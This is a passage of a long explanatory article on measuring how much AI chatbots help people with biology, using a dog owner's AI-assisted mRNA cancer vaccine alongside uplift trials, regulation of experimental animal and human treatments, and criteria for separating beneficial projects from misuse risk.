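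But Zhang and colleagues' novices also used the models poorly, and AI still helped them a great deal. Poor elicitation can explain the difference between the trials only if elicitation is harder in a laboratory, which it probably is. A test-taker can paste in the whole question, while someone in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out which details matter.

This overlaps with a third explanation, that experts write the test questions. A typical virology question describes the failed experiment in detail and lists possible answers, so an expert has already done some of the work a novice would otherwise have to do. OpenAI's results offer mixed support for this. The only laboratory test on which Astra fell below the expert threshold was a set of multiple-choice questions that OpenAI had rewritten to require open answers, partly to make them more realistic. But Astra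 comfortably passed the other open-answer test. SecureBio's biologists provide somewhat better evidence. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol meaningfully helped even experts, but that people still had to make up for its limited judgement, which a well-written question hardly tests.

The internet group may also catch up more easily in a laboratory. In the computer-based trial, people without AI barely improved over the hours they worked, and they got no indication of whether their answers were right. Laboratory participants could see when an experiment failed and try something else, and they had eight weeks to do so. Neither trial directly tested whether this feedback helps people catch up, but it would explain how AI could help a lot with a first answer and much less with the final result.

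The gap matters less to people who can get others to do the manual work, as Conyngham and the Citrini group did. The computer-based trial is the closer comparison for the work they did themselves, although, unlike the trial's participants, they were working on questions without known answers.

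## What real projects include that trials leave out

Conyngham used AI to plan a vaccine, and trained scientists then made it. Neither of the two large trials tested this arrangement. Hong and colleagues had novices do their own laboratory work, and Zhang and colleagues had them work entirely on a computer. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary comparing the two trials, points out that researchers have barely studied what happens when a novice plans an experiment with AI and trained staff carry it out.

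| | Rosie's vaccine | Laboratory trial | Computer-based trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | One man who decided to start | 153 recruits, mostly undergraduates | 57 recruits |
| Motivation | Saving his dog | Hourly pay and a completion bonus | Mostly hourly pay, with no bonus for right answers |
| Duration | About 13 months to the first injection | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours per task |
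| Technical skill | 17 years in machine learning and data analysis, no biology | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | New to biology; 47 of the 57 could program |
| Choice of goal | Free; he changed course twice | Set by the organisers | Set by the organisers |
| Access to other people | Scientists, a vet, the founder of a dog cancer charity | None | Each person answered alone |
| Supplies | He paid for sequencing and found laboratories to do the rest | Provided | Little needed beyond a computer |
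| Who judges success | Mostly the owner, by eye | Staff who didn't know who had AI | Markers with answer keys |

Most of these differences affect how many people succeed. They change uplift only if they affect people with AI differently from people without it, and it is often hard to guess which group would gain more.

### Time, motivation and the choice of goal

If AI mainly makes people faster, the measured uplift depends on when the trial stops. Suppose everyone finishes a task in 100 hours with AI or 200 hours without it. If the trial stops after 156 hours, everyone with AI will have succeeded and nobody without it will have. If it stops after 300 hours, both groups will have succeeded and there will be no measured uplift. Conyngham had no fixed deadline, though Rosie's illness gave him good reason to hurry.

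More time also lets people get better at using AI. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used a chatbot may show little uplift at first but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about AI. A longer trial could therefore find more uplift or less, depending on whether people learn to use AI faster than the internet group catches up.

The effect of motivation is similarly hard to predict. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants do. People in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, so they weren't obviously unmotivated, but few of them can have cared about their cell cultures as much as Conyngham cared about Rosie. A desperate owner will probably question a chatbot for longer than a paid volunteer would, but one without a chatbot will also read more papers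 and call more strangers. Strong motivation might therefore raise success rates both with and without a chatbot, and leave the gap between them no wider.

Freedom to choose the goal could matter more. Conyngham looked for a new drug, then tried to get an existing one, and then turned to a vaccine. Suppose each route has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. Someone who recognises dead ends early enough to try all three would succeed 27% of the time, compared with 10% for someone who only has time for one. If AI helps people abandon bad ideas sooner, it could nearly triple their chances without making them better at pursuing any one route. A trial that assigns everyone the same task can't measure this benefit.

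The freedom to change goals also makes success harder to define. For Rosie, success could have meant getting a vaccine made, shrinking a tumour or extending her life. A study of lay-led projects would have to choose one of these outcomes in advance. Getting the treatment made is the easiest to verify and depends most on the project's leader, but it doesn't show whether the animal benefits.

### Help that a task score misses

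Conyngham would have failed by the standards of the laboratory trial because he did none of the laboratory work himself. Much of the help he got from ChatGPT came before that work began. Vet Candy, a veterinary news site, describes ChatGPT as a research assistant that helped him navigate unfamiliar medical literature and plan his analysis. He also used it to find a genomics centre and deal with paperwork.

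He then had to persuade specialists to help him, and Fortune (2026) reports that he convinced the university's researchers. This was an achievement for a stranger with a sick dog. Participants in the trials didn't have to do anything similar, because the organisers had already provided whatever they needed. It is unclear how much AI contributed. ChatGPT may have helped him ask for the right things in the right terms, but his experience with large datasets probably also reassured the scientists.

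*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats this as a problem of *construct validity*, which means that a score reflects the ability people want to know about. A perfectly randomised trial can still lack construct validity and give "a credible answer to the wrong question". An expert on cybersecurity studies told Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

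The laboratory trial asked a narrow question, whether AI can teach laboratory skills, and answered it as well as its size allowed. A trial of that question shouldn't let participants hire a laboratory. But a dog owner can't learn from the laboratory trial's result whether a chatbot would help them get far enough that a laboratory agrees to take part.

Researchers could test this directly by asking novices to prepare a proposal for a harmless medical project, with or without AI, and having specialists decide whether they would take it on, without knowing which proposals involved AI. The specialists would have to check the substance carefully, because a chatbot can make an unworkable plan read like a professional one. The guidelines warn that AI can raise scores through this kind of superficial fluency.

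### What happens when people can ask for help

Hong and colleagues blocked outside contact for both groups to learn what a novice could do without human guidance. Allowing such contact could shrink or enlarge the measured uplift, depending on what the helpers do.

Suppose 10% of novices produce a workable plan without AI and 40% do so with it, which gives a risk ratio of 4. If everyone also consults a specialist who can fix half of the unworkable plans, the share rises to 55% without AI (10% plus half of 90%) and 70% with it (40% plus half of 60%). The ratio falls to about 1.3 because the specialist provides much of the help that the AI would have provided.

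Suppose instead that specialists accept only plans that already work and carry out 90% of them successfully. Then 9% of people succeed without AI and 36% with it. The ratio is still 4, and the gain is 27 percentage points. If the same novices had to do the manual work themselves, and only one in five of those with a working plan managed it, the gain would be just six points. A good plan is therefore worth much more to people who can get specialists to carry it out.

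Rosie's case probably involved both kinds of help. Conyngham had to convince the scientists before they would take part, but they may also have corrected mistakes in his design when they talked with him.

The Los Alamos pilot is one of the few laboratory studies in which participants could get help from experts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that experts offered help to anyone who was stuck, for instance with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. After two attempts, four of the five people with AI had completed the task. The paper reports three of five for the internet group, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two successes. The help seems to have benefited both groups, and the pilot was too small to show which benefited more. The paper also cautions that, because of this help, the internet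 group's success rate is an unreliable guide to what novices can do alone.

Critics of the laboratory trial have proposed letting both groups use everything available in real life, including other people, and giving only one group AI. This would be more realistic and would still isolate what AI adds. But helpers might consult a chatbot before replying, and the group without AI would then get AI advice secondhand. To prevent this, the researchers would have to supply the helpers and make sure they didn't use AI. Paskov and colleagues note that some uplift studies already give the comparison group access to human experts.

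### Why nobody can say what share of the vaccine was AI's

News reports disagreed about what the AI had done. One IBTimes UK headline was *Man Uses ChatGPT To Build A Personalised Cancer Vaccine for his Dog*, and another was *Australian Tech Founder Uses ChatGPT and AlphaFold to Design Dog Cancer Vaccine*. "Build" is wrong, because Thordarson's team built the vaccine. "Design" is closer, though accounts differ on how much of the design work was Conyngham's. Highleyman, writing for POZ, quotes a post in which Thordarson said he was proud to have been involved but that a viral thread about Rosie had missed some "nuances".

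Better reporting would settle who did which job, but it wouldn't show what percentage of the vaccine to credit to AI. The vaccine needed both a design and a laboratory. If either had been missing, there would have been no vaccine, so each seems to deserve all the credit. So does ChatGPT, if Conyngham couldn't have produced the design without it. The credit can't be split into percentages, just as a rectangle's area can't be split between its width and its length.

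Measuring uplift avoids this problem because it doesn't require dividing the credit. It compares Conyngham's chance of getting a vaccine made if he has AI with his chance if he doesn't. The same scientists are available in both cases, so their work counts neither for nor against the AI.

The finished vaccine is still poor evidence of how skilled the AI was. A professional laboratory can turn a mediocre design into a well-made injection, so the product's quality mostly reflects the laboratory's work. Judging the AI's contribution requires seeing the design before the experts improved it and having some test of whether the chosen targets were good.

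### Whether to study novices or experts

Most biological uplift trials have focused on novices, partly because of how AI developers define the danger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks largely call for uplift studies of non-experts. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Novices are also easier to recruit and compare. A postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years' experience are both experts, but they may perform very differently even without a chatbot.

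Another argument for worrying about novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would misuse biology to kill many people if they could. That would be about 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 or so with doctorates in biology. On these crude figures, if AI raised the experts' chances of success by 15 percentage points, a rise 1,500 times smaller among novices, or 0.01 points, would matter as much. No feasible trial could detect a change that small, so this argument gives no reason to expect novice trials to settle the matter.

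People who want more attention to experts reply that the calculation assumes every attempt is equally harmful and bad intentions are equally common in both groups. Some past attackers were highly trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior US biodefence researcher was probably responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. These cases are too few to establish how common dangerous experts are, but they show that some exist.

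Their stronger argument is that experts should benefit from a better model before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. If developers wait for novices to succeed in a trial before adding safeguards, they may act long after the model became useful to more skilled people. AI may have less to add for top specialists, who already know how to do much of what they want to do, but that reasoning is less convincing for people with some training who are stuck on one part of a problem.

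The evidence on whether experts gain more from AI is mixed. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers' ability to judge AI's answers may explain why other projects have reported bigger benefits than their trial did. In the trial itself, they found no sign that AI's effect on cell culture depended on people's experience of biology. But all the participants had little experience, and the test could have missed any difference that wasn't large. Anthropic's testers found Mythos 5 more helpful to people with more expertise, yet in the company's crop-disease exercise, two of the three generalist teams using that model beat every specialist team.

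Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. If working scientists have this problem too, novices' clumsiness can't fully explain it.

A trial of experts would also need a different measure of success. If 90% of experts can complete a task without AI, even a perfect assistant can't produce a risk ratio above 1.11. The time the work takes or the quality of the result would be better measures. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach in machine learning. METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus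 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

One of Hong's co-authors argued in an earlier METR post that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, because these trials will take longer to get right. Expert teams are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define when the work is new. Starting now seems sensible for judging the most serious risks. But trials with experts are a poor substitute for trials with laypeople when judging what chatbots do for dog owners and patients, though they may hint at what laypeople will later be able to do.

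### Where a skilled programmer fits

Conyngham was neither a typical novice nor an expert, and the published studies would have classified him in different ways. He would probably have qualified as a novice for the laboratory trial, whose screening covered only hands-on laboratory experience. Gupta and colleagues might have turned him away for knowing too little, because their biology participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, though they couldn't have finished a degree in one.

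The participants most like Conyngham were 47 people in the computer-based trial who were new to biology but had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Zhang and colleagues gave them the programming and long design tasks. AI helped a great deal on one programming task but made no clear difference on the 13-hour design exercise. Uplift therefore seems to depend heavily on the task even for people like Conyngham, although most of the 47 probably had much less experience than he did.

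Rating someone's skills in biology, data analysis, laboratory work and AI use separately would be more accurate than placing them on a single scale from novice to expert. Conyngham was experienced in data analysis and AI but a beginner in biology and laboratory work. He therefore had a skill that many of the laboratory trial's participants lacked, since one of their main weaknesses was using the models poorly. A programmer can also catch some of a chatbot's mistakes by running its code. But code can run without errors and still select the wrong mutations, and someone new to biology may not notice.

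After a year of reading about cancer and talking to scientists, he also knew far more than when he first opened ChatGPT. Calling him a novice throughout would overstate what AI can do for a beginner, but some of what he learned may have come from AI. A study would have to test people's knowledge repeatedly to separate these effects.

### How researchers propose to improve the trials

Several proposals would get more information from participants who don't finish. Hong and colleagues recommend tracking progress step by step, as they did after finding that few participants completed the core sequence. The Los Alamos team would go further and divide the work into separate segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. This would show which segments AI helps with, but not how often people could complete the whole project, because in real work an unnoticed mistake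 in one step can ruin the next.

Hong and colleagues also suggest giving people more time or running larger pilots, so that planners can estimate success rates more accurately. However, AI models are more likely to change during a longer trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update and that the older version was no longer available. Comparing results from before and after such a change is "comparing apples and oranges". The ChatGPT that Conyngham used in late 2024 was also not the one available a year later. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want developers to keep fixed model versions available for researchers.

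Another common recommendation is better training in using AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course and think future participants could get more training, more often. The experts also suggest testing participants' skill with AI beforehand and balancing the groups by skill. Extra training would bring the results closer to what the model makes possible, but further from what an ordinary user gets today. Researchers could estimate both by randomly assigning half of the participants with AI to get the extra training.

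The guidelines for AI trials recommend including people with different levels of skill and deciding in advance which groups to compare. Comparing groups takes many more participants. If half the people in a trial are novices and half are experts, detecting a difference between their uplifts takes about four times as many people as detecting an average uplift of the same size. The laboratory trial, with 153 participants, was already too small.

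Having each person work both with and without AI reduces the number of participants needed, because it removes many of the differences between people from the comparison. Gupta and colleagues used a version of this *crossover* design. One group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second, while another group had AI from the start. This let them distinguish AI's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. But the group that never had AI didn't return for the second day, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from having another day to think.

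A fairer version would give each person two different tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, and have half of them start with AI. This could work well for experts because they vary so much. But people who start with AI may learn things from it that help them on the second task, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

Better records would help both trials and real projects. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that reports on AI models often leave out basic facts about uplift studies: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" The guidelines also recommend that researchers document how much the AI did by itself and how people changed or accepted its answers. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best guess at regular intervals, which can show when AI improves or worsens an answer.

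Such records proved useful in the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the materials participants requested for the DNA task with those they used, according to their notebooks, and found that many participants whose choices were originally scored as correct had used the wrong materials.

A layperson leading a project could keep similar records, including dated chats, successive drafts and the changes experts asked for. Records like these from Conyngham's project could show whether a particular target came from him, a chatbot or a scientist, but not what he would have done without the chatbot. He might have found the same idea in a paper, hired a consultant or given up.

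To estimate that, researchers need similar people who don't have the same AI. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release new products in stages, which lets researchers compare people who get access early with people who have to wait. If a developer chose the early users at random, researchers could follow both groups' medical projects for a year and count how many people in each group persuaded a laboratory to take part. The people waiting would still have older chatbots, so the study would measure only what the new model added to those. But the participants would pursue goals they had chosen themselves, with whatever help they could find.

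## Rules for treating animals and rules for treating people

Rosie's vaccine was subject to regulation, even though Australia had approved no mRNA vaccine for any animal and Conyngham, who designed it, had no training in biology. He needed ethics approval before anyone could inject it. Rules on medicines and their manufacture also cover experimental treatments for animals, although nobody has published the permits or licences behind Rosie's vaccine.

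### The ethics application

"The red tape was actually harder than the vaccine creation," Conyngham said in The Australian's *Rescue dog Rosie’s cancer shrinks after world-first mRNA vaccine* (2026). He spent two hours every evening for three months typing a 100-page application, or about 180 hours in total.

Accounts differ on how the approval application fitted into the project. According to Roberts, Conyngham worked on it while Thordarson's team made the vaccine. The Australian reports that the vaccine was ready and he still had no approval. Both could be true if he started the application during manufacture and hadn't finished it when the vaccine was ready. TBPN Digest describes the three months as the length of an approval process. It says the process also required UNSW to change a government licence, because Rosie would get her injections elsewhere. No other account mentions this licence,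 and the digest is an unofficial summary of an interview, so the detail needs confirming.

Rachel Allavena already held an approval at the University of Queensland that solved the problem, so Conyngham's 100 pages may have been unnecessary.

No public account explains exactly what Allavena's approval covered. Her university was already testing experimental cancer vaccines in pets. The University of Queensland's *UQ launches vaccine trial for dogs with bone cancer* (2023) describes a trial of two vaccine formulations, and Allavena's own dog Barney had received an early version. But Rosie had a different cancer, and her vaccine was new. Either the approval was broad enough to include her or the university's ethics committee amended it. A committee that had approved a broad programme years earlier would not have examined Rosie's vaccine.

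### When saving a dog counts as research

In New South Wales, where UNSW made the vaccine, a pet's treatment needs review by an animal ethics committee if the law regards it as research. The research may begin only after that review, according to *Is Animal Ethics Committee approval required for your project?*, guidance from the state's primary industries department, NSW DPIRD. Veterinary treatment given to protect an animal's welfare doesn't need the review.

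The Animal Research Review Panel's *Differentiation between animal research and veterinary treatment* (2025), a state policy, tells committees to distinguish research from treatment by the work's primary purpose. An immediate threat to the animal and the use of accepted methods suggest treatment. Assessing a novel therapy or collecting data for publication suggests research.

Rosie's case had features of both treatment and research. Her life was in danger and Conyngham wanted to save her, but the vaccine was new and he planned to publish results from her blood. A cautious committee would probably have called it research, and Conyngham himself called it "a drug trial". Rosie received the injections in Queensland, which has its own animal welfare law, so the New South Wales policy is only an example of how one state distinguishes treatment from research.

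Even if the vaccine had been called treatment, a vet would have had to take responsibility for Rosie, so the decision would not have been left to Conyngham. New South Wales law reserves certain procedures for registered vets, including surgery and some medical treatment. It is generally an offence for anyone else to perform them, except researchers with the right authority.

"Research" in this legal sense can also include a test on a single animal, even if the test can't show whether something works. Therapeutic Innovation Australia describes Rosie's vaccine as "developed outside a clinical trial setting", which is consistent with her needing research approval. The approval meant only that it was acceptable to try the vaccine on her, not that anyone could learn from the result.

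### Medicines permits and manufacturing licences

A project with ethics approval must still follow the rules on medicines. The Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA) decides which animal medicines companies may sell. An undated page on its website says that it has approved no mRNA vaccine for animals and is still developing a framework for assessing them. The framework will cover whether a vaccine works in animals and whether it is safe for them, for the people who give it, for people who eat products from vaccinated livestock, and for the environment.

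The same page describes veterinary mRNA vaccines as still in research and development worldwide, but Roberts reports that several are approved for dogs and cats, against infections such as rabies. The two sources may define "mRNA vaccine" differently. Slides hosted by PDA, an association for pharmaceutical manufacturing, list self-amplifying RNA vaccines separately from mRNA vaccines, but some writers may count both as mRNA vaccines. Therapeutic Innovation Australia's *mRNA Innovation* reports that the APVMA is reviewing an mRNA vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, which farmers could use in an emergency if it is approved.

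The lack of an approved product limits what companies can sell, but it doesn't prevent research. The Australian Government's *Research Permit for Agricultural and Veterinary Products* explains that research trials of unregistered animal medicines need a permit. The APVMA also has a standing permit for small trials, and researchers who meet all its conditions, which include keeping any produce from the trial out of human food, may not need a separate one. None of the public accounts identifies a permit for Rosie's vaccine, but this is weak evidence that a required permit was missing, since reporters rarely mention such paperwork.

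TBPN Digest reports that Australia prohibits making mRNA vaccines outside licensed facilities. The PDA slides broadly support this for animal vaccines, since they say a manufacturing licence is needed even for products that have only a permit. They also mention that several universities had approached the APVMA, and that opinions differ on at what stage the quality rules for making medicines begin to apply. In exceptional circumstances, the APVMA can allow, for up to 90 days, manufacturing steps that would otherwise break the licensing rules. It isn't public which of these arrangements, if any, UNSW relied on.

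In Australia, the APVMA normally handles custom-made animal vaccines through permits instead of full registration. But it defines these vaccines as products made from microorganisms that a vet believes are causing disease. Rosie's vaccine was based on mutations in her tumour, so it falls outside that definition. The lack of a route designed for such a treatment probably made Conyngham's task harder.

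Australian law sometimes allows unapproved animal medicines to be used in ordinary care, outside a research project. Agriculture Victoria's *Off-label use of veterinary chemicals* explains that people in that state may, in some circumstances, use an unregistered product on a vet's written instructions. Rosie was treated outside Victoria.

### How the United States licenses a vaccine for one animal

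The main US law is the Virus-Serum-Toxin Act of 1913. It prohibits making, selling or shipping vaccines and similar products for animals unless the maker follows US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulations and works in a licensed establishment, according to USDA's *Viruses, Serums, Toxins, and Analogous Products* (2015). The maker also needs a licence for each product, which is awkward for personalised vaccines because every patient gets a different one.

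USDA's *Autologous Therapeutic Biologics* (2017), also known as Veterinary Services Memorandum 800.121, deals with this by licensing the manufacturing process. ("Autologous" means that the material comes from the patient.) A company must have a controlled, documented process in which batches differ only in which animal supplied the cells, tissue or genetic material. The route has three stages:

1. The company submits a scientific explanation of how the product acts through the immune system, raw data from earlier use and a detailed account of how it makes the product.
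2. If USDA accepts the concept, it can authorise the company to distribute the product as an experimental treatment for a year at a time. The company must set its criteria for safety and efficacy in advance, along with the minimum number of animals it will treat. Only vets can request the product, and owners must sign a consent form. The company reports doses and adverse events every three months.
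3. Once the data show safe use and a "reasonable expectation of efficacy", USDA can issue a renewable two-year licence. It expects companies to have enough data within two years but may give them longer.

The memorandum covers products based on an animal's own "genetic sequences", so Rosie's vaccine seems to fit. But in August 2026 Gamgee was still working with regulators to establish the appropriate route for such vaccines.

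"Reasonable expectation" is a lower standard than the one for human medicines, which normally need substantial evidence from well-controlled trials before a company can sell them in the United States. The memorandum doesn't require a comparison group. Even after licensing, the label must say that efficacy can't be assured, and the company can't advertise that the product works.

A low standard lets animals receive treatments sooner, but it may also allow years of use without clear evidence of whether they work. Vets use vaccines made from pets' own tumours, but PYMNTS reports that the American Animal Hospital Association's 2026 guidelines describe them as lacking strong published evidence. Another dog cancer vaccine, developed by Mark Mamula at Yale, had gone through eight years of clinical trials when the Association of American Universities reported that it was under USDA review.

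### The exemptions for vets and owners

9 CFR 107.1, *Exemptions from Preparation Pursuant to an Unsuspended and Unrevoked License* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), makes exceptions to US licensing for products that a vet prepares for animals in their own practice and for products that a person prepares solely for animals they own. The section's wording dates from 2015.

Congress ordered these exemptions in 1985, when it extended the Act to products that never cross a state line. Without them, a vet preparing a product for a single herd would need the same licences as a national manufacturer. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Guidelines for use of exempt biologics* gives a practical reason for the vet exemption. Some unusual diseases have no adequate licensed product, and a custom product from a licensed maker may not meet the need either. Owners are probably exempt because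 the Act mainly protects buyers and the animal trade, and people who treat their own animals have no customers.

Under the vet exemption, a vet must know the animal, take responsibility for its treatment and be available if something goes wrong. The vet must also keep records that federal officials can inspect, and must do all the work at their usual workplace without handing any of it to a commercial laboratory. The owner exemption covers only the owner's own animals. Under either exemption, nobody may ship a product that is worthless, contaminated, dangerous or harmful, and state rules and other federal laws still apply.

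Neither exemption describes what happened to Rosie, because Conyngham didn't make the vaccine himself and Allavena didn't make it in her practice. One university made it, and a vet at another university gave it to Rosie. Her story might suggest a gap in these rules, and the owner exemption is the closest thing to one.

The workplace condition was controversial when USDA added it in 2015. Critics argued that veterinary clinics are poor places for sterile production and that their staff know animal care better than laboratory work. Some feared that vets would lose access to customised vaccines against fast-changing viruses. USDA replied that the law had never let an unlicensed commercial laboratory make exempt products on a vet's behalf, and that such laboratories could apply for licences.

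The critics were probably right that a specialist laboratory would often make a better product. But the condition keeps exempt production small, because each vet can make only what their own practice can handle. Without it, one unlicensed company could supply vets across the country.

### What a person would need

Melissa Fullwood of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore says in the university's *AI Helped Find a Life-Saving Medicine for a Beloved Dog* (2026) that veterinary medicine offers more flexibility for experimental and compassionate use, and that new human treatments must go through rigorous clinical trials. The trial requirement holds for medicines that a company wants to sell, but Australia and the United States both make exceptions for individual patients who have run out of treatment options.

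In the United States, a doctor can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to allow an unapproved drug for one patient, under a scheme called *expanded access*. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative. The manufacturer must agree to supply the drug, and an ethics board or one of its members normally reviews the plan. In an emergency, the FDA can give permission by telephone and receive the paperwork later. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients get unapproved drugs without FDA permission, but only drugs that have completed a phase 1 trial in humans, which rules out a vaccine newly designed for one person.

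Expanded access can work for a treatment made for a single patient. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing treatment designed to correct his mutation. The FDA cleared the application in about a week, but a large team of specialists had first spent about six months developing the treatment and testing it, including in animals. No public account of Rosie's case describes tests of her vaccine in another animal first.

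The Special Access Scheme, run by Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), lets a doctor use an unapproved medicine without the agency's prior permission if the patient is likely to die within months, or to die early without prompt treatment. The doctor notifies the TGA afterwards. For less urgent cases, the doctor usually has to apply first. If the treatment is part of a clinical trial, a human research ethics committee has to approve it.

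| Patient and route | Main checks before treatment | Who consents |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in Australia, as research | Animal ethics committee; rules on medicines permits | Owner |
| Dog in the United States, experimental stage of licensing | USDA, state officials and the vet who requests the product | Owner |
| Dying person in Australia, Special Access Scheme | Treating doctor, who notifies the TGA afterwards | Patient or representative |
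| Seriously ill person in the United States, expanded access | FDA, ethics board and treating doctor | Patient or representative |

A dying Australian might therefore need less advance permission than Rosie did, but the dog's treatment was probably much easier to arrange. The law usually requires a licensed manufacturer to make a human medicine, and a doctor has to accept responsibility for injecting it. Few doctors would do that for an untested vaccine designed by a patient's relative. A hospital might also insist on its own review.

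### Whether to loosen the rules

*Man Successfully Designs mRNA Vaccine To Treat His Dog's Cancer*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls the ethics application "maddening". It argues that there was no need to involve "bioethical bureaucrats" because the vaccine could affect only Rosie, she was a dog, and Conyngham was competent to consent for her.

This argument leaves out the animal, whose interests an animal ethics committee is there to protect. Conyngham could consent to the risk, but Rosie, who would suffer if the vaccine went wrong, couldn't refuse it. Most owners want what is best for their dogs, but a desperate owner may keep trying treatments after it would be kinder to stop.

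Under the current rules, an owner can have a terminally ill dog put down without asking any committee, yet may need a 100-page application to try to save it. Some review is justified because a failed experiment may prolong suffering that a painless death would end, but three months of paperwork is too much for a dog that may have only months to live.

The paperwork probably delayed Rosie's treatment by less than three months, because some of it overlapped with manufacture. Conyngham turned to a vaccine in June 2025. If design took about two months and production slightly less than two, the vaccine would have been ready around October. Rosie had her first injection in December, so on this rough count, approval and the search for a vet delayed treatment by about two months. TBPN Digest reports that Conyngham now thinks the whole technical process could take four to six weeks. A three-month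 application would then take at least twice as long as designing and making the vaccine, and he sees faster approval as the biggest opportunity to save time.

Thordarson also wants change, and told Roberts that making personalised medicine accessible would mean rethinking how people pay for it and how governments regulate it. His institute makes mRNA treatments and could benefit from lighter rules, but his point about cost is reasonable, because the same amount of paperwork is a much heavier burden on a treatment for one patient than on a drug for a million.

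Justin Stebbing, an oncologist at Anglia Ruskin University, emphasizes testing more. In an article republished by Information Age, he calls for ways to test such approaches properly and to protect patients and animals from "false hope and unsafe experiments". He also thinks someone must decide who should get the treatments if they prove effective.

Stebbing and Reason partly address different problems. Reason objects to the permission an owner needs before a single treatment, while Stebbing wants people to find out whether such treatments work. Regulators could make the first treatment easier to approve and require a report on every animal, including those that die. This would reveal some of the failures that news coverage misses. USDA's experimental stage already works somewhat like this, but reports without a comparison group would leave the same doubts as Rosie's case.

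Reason's argument is also much weaker for a company than for one owner, so lighter rules for treating a single dog needn't extend to a business. If Gamgee starts selling vaccines widely, a mistake in its process could harm many animals, and owners could spend a lot on something that doesn't work.

Allavena's role suggests a practical compromise. Specialist centres could hold approvals in advance for carefully monitored one-off treatments, so owners wouldn't have to write their own applications. A committee would still protect the animals, and an experienced vet could turn down a bad proposal. The main weakness would be that many owners would never find Allavena. The Australian described her as the only veterinary researcher with the necessary approval, and Conyngham needed an introduction to reach her.

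### What the rules examine

The rules for treating animals cover the animal's welfare, the product's safety and quality, and, to varying degrees, whether the product works. An ethics committee can approve an experiment before anyone knows whether the treatment works, but a regulator deciding whether to license a product expects data. Australia's regulator, the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA), also considers farm produce and the environment, and it sends vaccines that contain genetically modified organisms to the gene technology regulator for evaluation.

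None of the animal rules described here requires makers to disclose whether they used AI. That is mostly sensible, because a vaccine's effect on a dog depends on its contents, whoever or whatever designed it. But AI could make the reviewers' work harder. A chatbot might choose a useless target, and the resulting vaccine could pass every safety check but have no effect. Chatbots also make long applications quicker to write, so committees may receive more of them.

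The rules on treatment also aren't designed to assess what else the maker could do with the same skills. Approving Rosie's vaccine didn't involve judging whether Conyngham could make something harmful, and refusing it wouldn't have taken away what he had learned. Changing the rules on treating dogs would therefore do little to prevent deliberate misuse of biology. Prevention depends on separate controls over AI models, materials and laboratories.

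## Telling useful empowerment from misuse risk

A chatbot that can help a dog owner plan a cancer vaccine has knowledge that might also help someone plan a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of how close beneficial and harmful work can be. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a blood pressure drug.

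A project's subject and its success are therefore both poor guides to whether it is dangerous. Rosie's vaccine, for example, is only weak evidence that AI has made misuse easier, mainly because the scientists who made it would have refused to make a weapon.

### Criteria for judging a project

The most important criterion is whether the product can spread, because a project can hurt more people if it does. An mRNA cancer vaccine like Rosie's can't pass from one dog to another because it carries instructions for pieces of protein, not for a whole virus. A contagious virus couldn't be recalled once released, and it could infect people who had never heard of the project.

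The harm an error would do needs to be considered separately, since some things that can't spread are still dangerous. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide put nobody else at risk, but he spent three weeks in hospital. A badly designed cancer vaccine might do nothing, or it might cause the immune system to attack healthy tissue.

Openness matters because it gives other people a chance to object. Conyngham had to explain his plan to a genomics centre, an RNA laboratory and a vet, and any of them could have turned him down. Accountability means an identifiable person must answer for the result and have the authority to stop the work. For Rosie's injections, that person was probably Rachel Allavena, who held the ethics approval.

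The last row of the table is a hypothetical case, added for comparison.

| Project | Can the product spread? | Who could object? | What could an error do? | Who is accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosie's vaccine | No | Scientists at two universities, an ethics committee | Harm one dog | Her vet, the universities and her owner |
| Citrini's toxin-binding proteins | No | Anthropic staff, two contract laboratories | Waste money, since nobody has received the proteins | Citrini, Anthropic and the laboratories |
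| The bromide experiment | No | Nobody until he reached hospital | Poison one man | Only himself |
| Vaccine research on a contagious virus | Yes | Colleagues, a biosafety committee, regulators | Start an outbreak | The lead scientist and the institution |

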